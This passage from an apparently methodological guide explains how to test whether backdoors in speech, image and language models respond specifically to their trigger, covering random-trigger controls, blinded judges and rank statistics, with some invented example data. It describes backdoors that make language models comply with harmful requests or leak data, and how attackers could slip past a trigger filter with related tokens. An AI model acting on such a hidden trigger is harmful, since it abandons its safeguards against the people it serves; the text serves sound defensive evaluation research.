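A tester who compared the target speaker on the telephone with other speakers in a studio would see only the top and bottom rows, where the three models have almost identical results, so all three would seem to respond to the speaker. The middle rows show that one of them would activate for nearly anyone on the telephone.

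Krčo and colleagues' tests of sound quality work the same way. They altered clips of Dench and of other speakers and ran both sets through Whisper-medium.

| Sound | Dench (%) | Other speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2 | 1.7 |
| Added noise | 81.4 | 2.1 |
| Echo | 83.5 | 1.3 |
| Telephone quality | 53.2 | 0.0 |

None of these kinds of sound activates the backdoor for other speakers, so the backdoor responds mainly to Dench's voice. Telephone quality roughly halves the success rate for Dench, although that figure varied enormously between the three training runs. The backdoor apparently uses parts of her voice that a telephone removes. Telephone recordings of other speakers would therefore be too easy a control for studio recordings of Dench.

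*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to respond to input length, so that a long enough conversation would make the model leak its history. The poisoned examples bundled length with content, and after naive training the content activated the backdoor even when the input was too short. A test that compared long poisoned-style conversations with short ordinary ones would have missed this. Testing every combination of length and content adds short conversations with the poisoned content, which show whether content alone activates the backdoor, and long conversations with ordinary content, which show whether length alone does.

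Some combinations are hard to obtain. A tester can filter a studio recording to sound like a telephone call but can't easily record Judi Dench with a different natural accent. Testing other speakers with her accent can show that the accent isn't sufficient to activate the backdoor, but not whether it is necessary. Each additional two-valued attribute also doubles the number of combinations, so it makes sense to combine only the attributes most likely to explain the result and hold the rest constant.

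### Specific to a category or to one member

A backdoor can be specific to a whole category. In *SilentCall*, every date in 2026 is a correct trigger, so if a tester counted 14 March 2026 as a random trigger, the backdoor would wrongly look unspecific. The tester should instead average the ASR over dates drawn from the whole year, including dates that weren't in the training data, and take the controls from other years. The hardest controls are the last day of 2025 and the first day of 2027.

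The same applies to a backdoor that responds to a person or a topic. The correct triggers for Dench must be new recordings of her, because a model that had only memorised the training clips would also succeed on those clips.

In other cases, the claim is about one member of a category. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that drops its safety rules when a request is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. The paper's search method found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, but they didn't activate the backdoor, so archaic role-play in general is not the trigger. Other lines from the play might still activate it, because the role-play prompts changed both the wording and the layout.

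A tester who doesn't know which kind of backdoor the attacker intended can try triggers that are less and less similar to the known one. For the Shakespeare backdoor, the tester would place the same request between the original two lines, then between other lines from the same passage, lines from elsewhere in the play, verse by other writers of the period, and modern prose. If the success rate stays high throughout the play and drops with other writers, the backdoor is specific to *Romeo and Juliet* rather than to the two lines.

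## Scoring the outputs and comparing the rates

A test with 30 random triggers and 200 inputs produces 6,000 outputs per model, not counting those for the correct trigger. The tester must decide which outputs contain the payload and then work out how much evidence the resulting rates provide.

### Which inputs and outputs to count

The attack success rate (ASR) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, whether the trigger is random or correct. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) and *BITE* (2022), which attacks text classifiers, all leave such inputs out.

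Suppose a task has ten equally common classes, and the classifier always labels target-class images correctly. If a trigger's true success rate is $r$, including those images changes the measured rate to $0.1+0.9r$. A different mistake is to count successes only on eligible inputs but divide by the size of the whole test set, which gives $0.9r$. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) does this in its formula.

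| True rate (%) | Target-class inputs included (%) | Divided by the whole test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| 96 | 96.4 | 86.4 |

Including the target class raises every rate, especially low ones. A random trigger that never works appears to work on a tenth of the inputs, or on half of them in a two-class task such as judging film reviews. Leaving the target class out of the successes but still dividing by the whole test set lowers every rate, so a perfect attack scores only 90%. Either mistake shrinks the gap between 96% and 5% from 91 points to about 82.

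Some backdoors are meant to work on only one class of input. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) measures success on images from the one class that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. For a backdoor like that, the tester should also apply the random triggers only to inputs from that class.

With language models, testers may want to drop harmful requests that a model answers even without a trigger. They should choose which requests to drop before the test, using the reference model or a separate batch of answers. If they drop every request that the backdoored model answered without a trigger during the test, its no-trigger baseline will be 0% regardless of its true rate.

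The payload also has to be defined the same way in every cell. Chen and colleagues applied their confidence threshold only to the correct key, which put their backdoor at a disadvantage in the comparison. Applying a threshold only to random triggers would be misleading. If a random trigger produces the target label on 20% of inputs, but with high confidence on only 3%, the threshold would cut its measured rate from 20% to 3%.

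When the outputs are robot movements, the success rate can depend a lot on how success is defined. For the backdoor that responds to the bracketed word DISRUPT, Syeda and Elmahallawy report a success rate of 71% when they score the first predicted movement. Across all 50 predicted steps, 66.7% match the attacker's target, and two measures of the whole sequence give 100%. Any of these definitions could be reasonable, but a tester who chose after seeing the results could pick the one that made the backdoor look most specific.

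### Hiding the trigger from the judge

When a judge decides whether an answer contains the payload, its mistakes affect every rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it is supposed to apply, such as whether an expert would say that a response breaks a company's policy. The paper discusses jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, but the same problem arises with backdoors.

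Suppose the judge recognises a share $s$ of real payloads and wrongly reports a payload in a share $f$ of the other answers. A true rate $r$ then becomes

$$\hat r=s\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same in every cell, the judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two triggers but don't reverse it. With $s=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, a true gap of 90 points is measured as 81.

Errors that depend on the trigger are worse. Suppose the correct trigger and the random triggers all have a true rate of 5%, but the judge can tell which trigger is supposed to work and wrongly flags more outputs when it appears. If $f$ is 20% for the correct trigger and 5% for the others, the measured rates are about 24% and 9.5%, and the judge's errors account for the entire gap of about 14 points.

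To prevent this, the tester should show the judge the original request and the answer, but not the trigger, the name of the model or the cell. The tester should also shuffle the answers and mask the trigger in any answer that repeats it. A person can check a random sample from each cell, also without knowing which cell it came from, to see whether the judge makes more mistakes in some cells than in others.

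### Fixing the sampling settings

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour the test measures.

Sampling at temperature zero could hide a partly working random trigger. Suppose the payload is a single token, and the trigger raises its probability from 1% to 45% on every input, while a harmless token has a probability of 55%. The trigger would succeed 45% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. The tester should normally use the temperature at which people will run the model. For a one-token payload, the tester can also record the token's probability directly. Miller recommends this where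 possible because it removes sampling noise.

Mixing temperatures can skew the comparison even when the average success rate doesn't change. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts spread over a much wider range as the temperature rose.

The number of attempts also has to be the same for every trigger. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing the success rate of a single attempt with the rate when an attacker keeps the best of many attempts. A trigger that works on 5% of independent attempts has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten. If a tester samples several answers per input, the rate should be the share of all answers that contain the payload, not the share of inputs with at least one such answer.

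### Counting triggers, not outputs

In a hypothetical test, a backdoor has the trigger "Copper lantern:". The correct trigger succeeds on 192 of 200 harmful requests, or 96%. The tester then puts 30 random headers of the same form, such as "Walnut ferry:", on the same 200 requests. Twenty-nine of them succeed about 5% of the time, and one succeeds 68% of the time.

One of the 30 headers worked on 68% of the requests, but the mean is (29 × 5 + 68) / 30, or about 7%. That header is better evidence of how specific the backdoor is than the other 29 are. A paper that compared 96% with 7% would hide it and give the impression that other headers hardly ever work. If one in 30 headers of this form works, someone trying them at random would need about 30 attempts on average to find one.

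The tester should therefore publish the success rate of every random trigger, along with the mean, the median, the maximum and the number of triggers tested. The number matters because the maximum tends to rise with more triggers. Even if all 30 headers had a true rate of 5%, the highest measured rate would probably be about 8% by chance. A rate of 68% is far too high to be explained this way, but the tester should still run that header again on new requests to get a fresh estimate.

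This pattern also occurs in real tests, such as the one with Judi Dench's accent, where two of the 16 speakers accounted for every false activation.

For estimating how random headers behave in general, the sample size is 30 headers, not 6,000 outputs, because each header produced 200 of the outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the mean success rate, calculated from the 30 headers' success rates, is about 3% to 11%. Treating every output as independent would wrongly narrow it to about 6.5% to 7.7%.

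The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. If each trigger has $m$ outputs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs that share a trigger, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 200 outputs per trigger and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 60.7. The 6,000 outputs therefore provide as much information about the mean as about 99 independent outputs (6,000 / 60.7). In the invented data, the correlation is closer to 0.2, so they are equivalent to about 150 independent outputs.

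Miller reports the same problem in ordinary language-model tests. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When he accounted for the shared passages, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) was about three times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9.

The formula also suggests that it is better to test more triggers with fewer requests each. Testing 300 triggers with 20 requests each still takes 6,000 outputs, but at a correlation of 0.3 these are worth about 900 independent outputs instead of 99. The rate for each trigger is less precise. A trigger with a true rate of 68% could easily score 50% or 85%, but either score would be high enough to attract attention. Sampling more answers to the same requests is less useful because it doesn't add any triggers.

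The formula assumes that every trigger has the same number of outputs, that any two outputs from one trigger are equally correlated, and that the tester drew the triggers independently. It also does not account for the tester using the same requests with every trigger, when some requests get harmful answers more easily than others.

The Multi-Bootstrap, introduced in *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), can handle both sources of variation. It repeatedly draws new samples of the training runs and test inputs, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the original average is. A tester can adapt the method by resampling triggers instead of training runs. In the invented example, about 36% of the new samples would leave out the 68% header, so the interval would depend heavily on that one header. This is another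 reason to publish all 30 rates.

The tester can compare the correct trigger with the header that scored 68% by taking the difference between their results on each request, as Miller recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. The average difference is 28 points. Its standard error would be 3.2 points if the header worked only on requests where the correct trigger also worked, compared with 3.6 if the tester ignored the pairing. "Copper lantern:" is clearly the stronger trigger, although the other header also works well.

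### Ranking the correct trigger among the controls

A rank test can show whether the correct trigger does better than we would expect if it were just another random draw. If $K$ is the number of random triggers and $b$ is the number that do at least as well as the correct one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+K}$$

In the invented example, none of the 30 random headers matches the correct trigger's 96%, so $p=1/31$, or about 0.03. If "Copper lantern:" were just another random header, each of the 31 headers would be equally likely to have the highest rate, so it would have a 1 in 31 chance of ranking first.

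The formula counts the correct trigger among the 31. Leaving it out would give a p-value of 0/30, or zero, which would mean that the result could never happen by chance. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this common shortcut produces too many false positives. With 30 controls and a cutoff of 0.05, the shortcut would declare a result significant if the correct trigger ranked first or second. An ordinary header would rank that high in 2 of 31 tests, or 6.5% of the time, which is more than the intended 5%.

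The smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of controls. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and 0.01 takes at least 99. Testing 20,000 requests instead of 200 wouldn't lower the minimum of 1/31. As Phipson and Smyth point out, a test with few controls is still valid but less able to detect a real difference.

An auditor who tests many models needs more controls for each one. If they check 1,000 clean models, each with one suspected trigger and 30 controls, about 32 of the suspected triggers will rank above all their controls by chance. Phipson and Smyth make this point about studies that test thousands of genes, where p-values of exactly zero remain significant after any correction for the number of tests.

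The rank test's most important assumption is that the correct trigger is comparable with the controls. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) explains that this kind of test works because its comparison samples come from the distribution that the hypothesis describes. It also discusses a related test that produced too many false positives because researchers used only "balanced" rearrangements of their data.

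For triggers, the assumption means that the procedure for drawing controls could also have produced the correct trigger. "Copper lantern:" could plausibly have come from the same list as "Walnut ferry:". If the controls were random letters placed mid-sentence, "Copper lantern:" would probably still rank first, but that might be because of its position or form. The p-value would be 1/31 in both cases, but only the comparison with similar headers would be evidence that the words matter.

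An optimised string could also rank first in a model without a backdoor. To account for this, the tester should subtract each trigger's success rate in the reference model from its rate in the backdoored model, and rank the triggers by the difference. This applies the idea of the four-cell contrast to each trigger. If the optimised string works equally well in both models, its difference is zero, however high its success rate.

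If the controls exclude near copies of the trigger, a high rank shows that the correct trigger does better than patterns unlike it, but not that it does better than its near variants. The controls should also be drawn independently. Thirty headers that all begin with "Walnut" would be closer to a test of that one word than to a test of 30 different headers.

Ties count against the correct trigger. If it succeeds on every request and five of the 30 controls do too, the p-value is 6/31, or about 0.19. Counting ties this way makes the test conservative, especially when many triggers score exactly 0% or 100%.

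The p-value doesn't measure how specific the backdoor is. It would still be 1/31 if the correct trigger succeeded 69% of the time and all 30 controls 68%. In the main example, it is the same with or without the header that succeeded 68% of the time. The tester should therefore report it together with the success rates.

### When none of the controls works

Suppose instead that none of the 30 random headers works. The tester first has to define "works", for example as success on at least 20% of the requests. If a share $q$ of all possible headers works, the chance that 30 independent draws all miss them is $(1-q)^{30}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

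$$q=1-0.05^{1/K}$$

The bound is about 9.5% for 30 controls and about 1% for 300. It is approximately $3/K$ for $K$ controls. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, which it credits to Hanley, to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. If a surgeon has done 100 operations without the complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

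The divisor in this formula should be the number of triggers. If the tester divided 3 by the 6,000 outputs instead, the bound on the share of headers that work would be 0.05%, which is nearly 200 times too low.

The bound falls as more random triggers fail. It is 63% when three random pairs of glasses all fail to activate the backdoor, and 1% when 300 pairs all fail. Neither bound strictly applies to glasses that a researcher chose by hand, as Chen and colleagues did.

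The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the controls. For the black and white patch with 12,021 permitted layouts, about 120 layouts could still work after 300 failures in a row. The result would not apply to coloured patches.

An upper bound isn't an estimate of the activation rate, either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using 95% upper bounds in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. If users typed a million unusual headers a day, multiplying by the 9.5% upper bound would give 95,000 accidental activations a day. That figure would be so high mostly because the test used only 30 headers.

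In the main example, one header worked, so the tester can't use the formula for zero events. The corresponding upper bound for one success in 30 is about 15%.

### Variation between training runs

The tests so far use one trained model. Training the same backdoor again with different random starting weights, or the training examples in a different order, may produce a model that responds differently to random triggers. Testing more triggers and inputs on the same model can't show how large this variation is.

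Many researchers had used a single published copy of BERT. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies with nearly the same recipe. On most tasks, the original's score fell within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 on one task and did worse than they did on a question-answering test. Sellam and colleagues conclude that results from one copy may not hold for the training procedure in general.

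Random-trigger success rates could vary more between training runs than ASRs do, because backdoor training usually doesn't penalise success on wrong triggers. In an invented example, five runs all have an ASR of 96%, but random headers succeed 5% of the time in four runs and 60% in the fifth. Krčo and colleagues found that their speech backdoor varied a great deal between three training runs when they tested it on telephone-quality recordings.

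Researchers often repeat the training without repeating the test for specificity. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used a photograph of a face as the key and added five poisoned examples to the training data. They repeated the experiment ten times, and the ASR was 100% each time. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with an ASR below 100% would still be 26%. These results show that the attack worked reliably, but not that it was specific in every run.

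How researchers summarise the runs also matters. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* reports the average ASR over ten trials, which could hide one complete failure. Wang and colleagues put eight backdoors into each of four language models and report an ASR of at least 87% on 100 prompts for every backdoor. This minimum rules out a complete failure among the 32 backdoors, but it doesn't show what ASR the researchers would get if they trained the same backdoor in the same model again.

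Khilar counts separately trained models, so "6/8" means the method for finding triggers worked on six of eight models. A claim about an attack's specificity should also count separately trained models. The researcher can train several backdoored models and test them all with the same random triggers and inputs. Pairing each one with a clean model that has the same starting weights and order of examples also helps, because differences that affect both models then largely cancel out.

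An auditor deciding whether to use one downloaded model doesn't need any of this, because the claim is only about that model and testing it is enough.

### What to report

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that includes rules for error bars. Authors should state which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For a trigger that succeeds on 2 of 100 inputs, the simplest formula gives a 95% interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

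A reader needs the following information to check a specificity test. The entries on the right are for the invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The payload depends on "Copper lantern:" and not on other two-word headers |
| Models | One backdoored model and one clean fine-tune of the same base, with exact versions |
| Training runs | One, so the claim covers only this model |
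| Eligible inputs | 200 harmful requests, with the rule for excluding others |
| Random triggers | How the tester drew the 30 headers, the full list, the random seed and every rejected draw |
| Possible exposure | Whether any of the 30 headers appeared in the training data |
| Payload rule | The judge, its instructions, what it could see and how often a person disagreed with it |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length and number of answers per request |
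| Correct trigger | 192 of 200, or 96% |
| Each random trigger | All 30 rates, with a mean of 7%, a median of 5% and a maximum of 68% |
| Other cells | The no-trigger baseline for both models, and all trigger results for the clean one |
| Uncertainty | An interval that treats the header, not the output, as the unit |
| Rank test | 1/31, with the reasons for considering the headers comparable |
| Changes | Anything the tester decided after seeing results, with the rates before and after |

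If space is short, the paper can put the individual rates and the list of random triggers in a data file. It should still give the number of random triggers and the maximum rate wherever it gives the mean rate, including in the abstract.

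## What it means when random triggers also work

If the 30 random headers in the "Copper lantern:" test had succeeded on 60% of the harmful requests instead of 7%, the payload would not depend on those two words. The tester couldn't tell from the 60% alone what it does depend on, but could usually narrow down the possibilities by checking the other cells of the comparison and the rates for individual triggers.

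| Possible cause | Pattern in the results | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model is weaker in general | The no-trigger rate is about as high as the random-trigger rate | Run the reference model without a trigger, and check the suspect model's ordinary abilities |
| Any added text activates the backdoor | The no-trigger rate is low, and nearly every control works | Add ordinary sentences in the same place |
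| A family of tokens activates it | Success falls as the controls become less like the trigger | Draw controls at several distances from the trigger |
| Training hardly covered the distinction | Wrong triggers from the training data fail, but new ones work | Retrain with more kinds of wrong trigger, then test kinds left out |
| The controls are faulty | A few controls account for most successes, or the controls also work on the reference model | Check for shared tokens and exposure in training, then draw new controls |

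Several causes can apply at once. For instance, a model often responds to a whole family of tokens because it had too little training on telling them apart. The no-trigger rate is the best place to start, because measuring it takes only one extra answer per request and a high rate can explain all the other results.

### When the payload appears without a trigger

SteerEdit, the attack in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edits a model's weights so that a trigger pushes the model's internal state towards compliance. A mathematical constraint keeps the edit from affecting text without the trigger. With "cf" as the trigger, an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 53.5% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark when the trigger was present and 2.3% when it was absent.

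When the researchers removed the constraint, the two rates became 65.5% and 63.7%. The model also kept only 61% of its original performance on general tests, compared with 99% under the constraint. They didn't try random triggers on this model, but almost any string would probably have appeared to work about 64% of the time without having any effect.

The choice of requests can also cause a high no-trigger rate. Before any editing, Llama-2-7b-chat complied with 0.3% of the StrongREJECT requests but 28.7% of those in DAN, a set built from jailbreak prompts. After the SteerEdit attack, its no-trigger rates were 1.0% and 30.1%, so the high rate on DAN came almost entirely from the requests, not the edit. In such a case, a tester should switch to requests that the reference model refuses.

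### Common words as triggers

The SteerEdit researchers also built the backdoor with four triggers, each in its own copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The unedited model complied about 1% of the time.

| Trigger | Compliance with the trigger (%) | Compliance without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 53.5 | 2.3 |
| "ek" | 53.0 | 2.8 |
| "here" | 65.9 | 61.3 |
| "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" | 28.8 | 1.0 |

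Judged by ASR alone, "here" is the best of the four. But it adds less than five points to what the model does anyway.

Few harmful requests contain the word "here", so the usual worry about common words, that people will type them by accident, can't explain the 61.3%. The paper suggests that "here" is too entangled with ordinary contexts. If the model represents the word much like the rest of its input, no edit can have a large effect on one without affecting the other. The two rates are very close to those of the model edited without the constraint, which suggests that this model is also weaker in general. The paper doesn't give the model's scores on general tests, which would help to confirm this.

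The three-word phrase had the fewest false activations but also the lowest attack success rate (ASR). In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, longer triggers also had fewer false activations, but their ASR was higher.

### When any added text works

If the no-trigger rate is low and nearly every control succeeds, the model may be responding to the presence of any extra text. Training data can make this the easiest rule to learn. Suppose every refused prompt in the data starts with the request itself, while every answered prompt starts with "Copper lantern:". The rule "comply if something comes before the request" fits all the examples.

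To test whether any opening text works, the tester replaces the random headers with ordinary text, such as "Good morning." or "I have a question." If these openings succeed about as often as "Walnut ferry:", any text works. If they fail, the model probably responds to odd text or to short headers, and the tester can use controls that more closely match the trigger to find out which. The tester should also try the same openings on the reference model, in case politeness alone makes a model more willing to answer.

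### Pieces of the trigger in a pruning study

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) propose disabling backdoors by weakening the neurons that carry them. To motivate this defence, they used three known attacks to put backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then tried ten alternative triggers for each backdoor on 50 harmful requests, and a language model judged whether each response answered the request.

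All the alternatives were pieces of the correct trigger. The averages below are calculated from the individual rates.

| Model | Correct trigger | Its rate (%) | Average of ten pieces (%) | Weakest piece (%) | Strongest piece (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | "BadMagic" | 70 | 43 | "BadM" and "gic", 32 | "BadMag", 66 |
| Llama-2 | "Discussing OpenAI" | 66 | 55 | "Dis", 36 | "cussing OpenAI", 70 |
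| Llama-2 | "Current year: 2024" | 66 | 53 | "Cur", 30 | "t year: 2024", 70 |
| Qwen2.5 | "BadMagic" | 50 | 28 | "gic", 6 | "BadM", 48 |
| Qwen2.5 | "Discussing OpenAI" | 38 | 35 | "enAI" and "AI", 22 | "OpenAI", 44 |
| Qwen2.5 | "Current year: 2024" | 58 | 37 | "Current yea", 20 | "Current year:", 60 |

With only 50 requests per rate, differences of a few points mean little, but large differences are informative. In Qwen2.5, "Current year:" worked about as well with no year after it, so its backdoor doesn't seem to depend on 2024.

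The pruning study by Li and colleagues concludes that the trigger "is not unique" and that its effect is "largely invariant to its specific surface form". The second claim goes well beyond the evidence. The experiment included no words unrelated to the trigger, and in Qwen2.5 "BadM" succeeded eight times as often as "gic".

The first claim may be right, but the paper reports no results for two controls, the same strings on unpoisoned models and the backdoored models without a trigger. Its conclusion therefore assumes that both rates would have been low.

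There is some reason to doubt this for Llama-2. In its three backdoored versions, the weakest pieces all succeeded between 30% and 36% of the time. If those models comply with about 30% of the requests even without a trigger, "gic" and "Cur" have no effect. The poisoned data consisted of 50 harmful requests, all with the trigger, and the paper mentions no examples of refusals without it. In Kong and colleagues' "BadMagic" run, a model trained without such refusals complied 90% of the time when the trigger was absent.

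Other results suggest lower baselines. Llama-2 complied only 18% of the time when "Discussing OpenAI" came at the end of the request instead of the start. If the model complied with a third of requests whatever they contained, we would expect a rate closer to a third, unless text at the end makes refusal more likely. The 6% for "gic" makes it unlikely that Qwen2.5's "BadMagic" version is weak in general or responds to any added text. Its results look more like a response to a family of tokens.

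So the six models may not all have the same problem. Running each on the 50 requests with nothing added would take only 300 more answers. If the "BadMagic" version of Llama-2 then complied 30% of the time, "BadMag" would still be an effective trigger and "gic" would not. If it complied 2% of the time, even "gic" would be activating the backdoor, and the next step would be to try unrelated strings of the same length. A baseline from another study couldn't replace this test, because unedited Llama-2's compliance depends so much on the requests.

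Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for strings that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, and found strings such as "DEV grpcCONS", which look nothing like the original triggers. In each of five models, the found strings' average success rate was within three points of the original triggers' average. But the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, so the selection partly explains the similarity. Some of the strings may also be ordinary jailbreaks that would work on an unpoisoned model, like Kong and colleagues' optimised trigger.

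The defence provides better evidence that the strings and the triggers are related. The researchers used the strings to choose about 0.1% of the neurons, and weakening those neurons cut the original triggers' average success from 65% to 2.5%. The strings and the triggers therefore seem to work partly through the same neurons, but the same drop could occur if weakening those neurons made the models refuse more in general.

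### Neighbouring tokens in image models

In *TOKENSCANNER*, Liu and Zhang (2026) suggest how a family of triggers could arise. They study LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that people download to give a text-to-image model a new style or subject. With a backdoored adapter, a trigger in the prompt makes the model draw something the attacker chose. Their method, TokenScanner, measures how strongly an adapter responds to each token in the vocabulary, without generating images. In tests on 840 backdoored adapters, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger 89% of the time.

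Many of the other high-ranking tokens were close to the trigger in meaning or spelling. If the trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may score highly. Liu and Zhang report that most fragments of the trigger and most of these similar tokens could produce the payload too. They suggest that the backdoor affects "a local token region" rather than only the exact trigger.

Their derivation shows why this might happen. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that the adapter makes to one of the model's weight matrices, and $h(w)$ the model's representation of a token $w$. If training includes $n$ examples with the trigger, then approximately

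$$\Delta W\,h(w)\approx-\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)\,\bar h_t^{\top}h(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta_i$ is the error signal from example $i$, and $\bar h_t$ is the part of the trigger's representation that stays the same across prompts. Only the final product $\bar h_t^{\top}h(w)$ varies between tokens, so the size of the response depends on how closely a token's representation aligns with the trigger's. A close neighbour of the trigger produces nearly the full response. The approximation leaves out training examples without the trigger, which could train the adapter not to respond to these neighbours.

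This is limited evidence about random triggers, because Liu and Zhang chose the tokens from the top of the ranking, where success was most likely. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary might never produce the payload. Liu and Zhang also don't report how many neighbours they tested or how often each one worked.

For six of the study's seven attack settings, the researchers also trained 120 benign adapters with the same configuration as the backdoored ones, and TokenScanner flagged none of them. The seventh attack edits the weights directly, so it has no training to copy. The detection scores therefore don't just reflect how the researchers trained the backdoored adapters. But this control covers only the detection score. Testing the claim about neighbours would require giving the benign adapters the same tokens and counting how often the attacker's image appears.

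With the password-like trigger "pass=9071", more than 900 neighbouring tokens also had raised scores, and detection got worse. TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest, which gives a value near 1 if a few tokens stand out. If 900 tokens score about equally, the ratio is about 0.25. The researchers restored full detection by using the 1,000 and 4,000 highest scores in the ratio instead. They didn't test how many of the 900 tokens produce the payload.

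To check whether the backdoor responds to a family of similar tokens, a tester can rank possible controls by their similarity to the trigger and draw some from each part of the ranking. The rates below are invented.

| Controls | Responds to a family (%) | Responds to any text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar 1% of the vocabulary | 74 | 62 |
| Next 9% | 31 | 60 |
| Next 40% | 6 | 61 |
| Least similar half | 3 | 59 |

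The similarity scores should come from a clean model. For image triggers, *Gradient Shaping* (2023) defines the "trigger effective radius" as the smallest change to the trigger area that alters the model's prediction, averaged over many images. A large radius means that many similar triggers also work.

### Gaps in the training data and faulty controls

A model can learn to ignore the wrong triggers in its training data and still respond to others, as the robot backdoor did with new words in square brackets and the composite backdoor did with both words in the wrong place. Often the data contain no wrong triggers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) trains a jailbreak backdoor with extra data that keep the model safe when the trigger is absent, but it also removes every example that contains any of the trigger's tokens from the training datasets. If the trigger has several tokens, the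 model may then never see one of them paired with a normal answer, so nothing in its training teaches it to require the whole trigger.

A researcher who can retrain the model can add training examples that pair several kinds of wrong trigger with normal answers, then test the model on other kinds of wrong trigger. If the backdoor's success rate falls on those other kinds too, random triggers probably worked because the original training data lacked such examples. If it falls only on the kinds added to the training data, the model has learned some exceptions to a broad rule.

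The tester should first rule out faulty controls before attributing the result to the backdoor. If the random triggers also often produce the payload on the reference model, the problem is in the controls or the task. If only a few random triggers work, they may share tokens with the real trigger or have appeared in training. In that case, a new set without those flaws should work much less often.

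The "other triggers" in published results may be correct triggers for separately trained backdoors rather than controls. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which studies backdoors in multi-turn conversations, reports high attack success rates for the alternative trigger words "innate" and "recessive". It gives results for each word at several poisoning rates, so the researchers apparently trained new backdoors on these words.

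### An imprecise backdoor or a region of inputs

If the controls are sound and inputs similar to the trigger still activate the backdoor, there are two interpretations. The backdoor may be imprecise, meaning the attacker wanted a response to one string and training didn't quite achieve it. Or the model may have learned to respond to a region of similar inputs that includes the trigger, rather than to a specific string.

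An attacker can intend a single trigger while the model responds to a whole region of similar ones. The region seems to describe the model more accurately. In Liu and Zhang's approximation, the response depends on similarity, and the exact trigger has no special status. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* assumes that an image trigger keeps working after small changes, since a practical attack has to survive resizing and JPEG compression. Any such backdoor must respond to at least a small region. The language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues is also consistent with this description. With further clean training, near triggers stopped working much earlier than the correct one, as if the region had shrunk around it.

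Calling the working triggers a region is useful only if it predicts which new strings will work, since any collection of triggers can be called a region after the fact. A tester could use one set of controls to estimate how success falls with distance, then check the estimate on a second set. Repeating the training would also help. If "Copper kettle:" activates the backdoor in all five trained models, it probably belongs to the region that the attack produces. If each model instead responds to a different, unrelated set of strings, the extra triggers are closer to random errors.

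Neither interpretation applies to the model edited with "here". It complied with most requests without the trigger, so little of its compliance can be attributed to any trigger.

### Filtering one known string

A defender who learns that "BadMagic" is a trigger may delete it from every input. How much this helps depends on why other inputs also work. If the model is generally weakened, deleting the trigger does almost nothing. For example, deleting "here" from the inputs to the SteerEdit model would lower compliance only from 65.9% to about 61.3%. If any added text activates the backdoor, an attacker can add different text.

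If the backdoor responds to a family of tokens, an attacker can get around a filter that blocks one trigger by using a related one. In Llama-2, "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time and "BadMag" 66%, so an attacker could evade a filter for the full word by dropping its last two letters, with only a four-point drop in success. Li and colleagues call this kind of filter "brittle and easily circumvented". Blocking the whole family isn't very practical either, since it may include hundreds of tokens, some of them ordinary words.

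The SteerEdit paper also warns against relying on a list of known triggers, but its reason is that an attacker can build the next backdoor on a rare string that isn't on the list. Filtering "cf" would still work well for a model that responds only to "cf".

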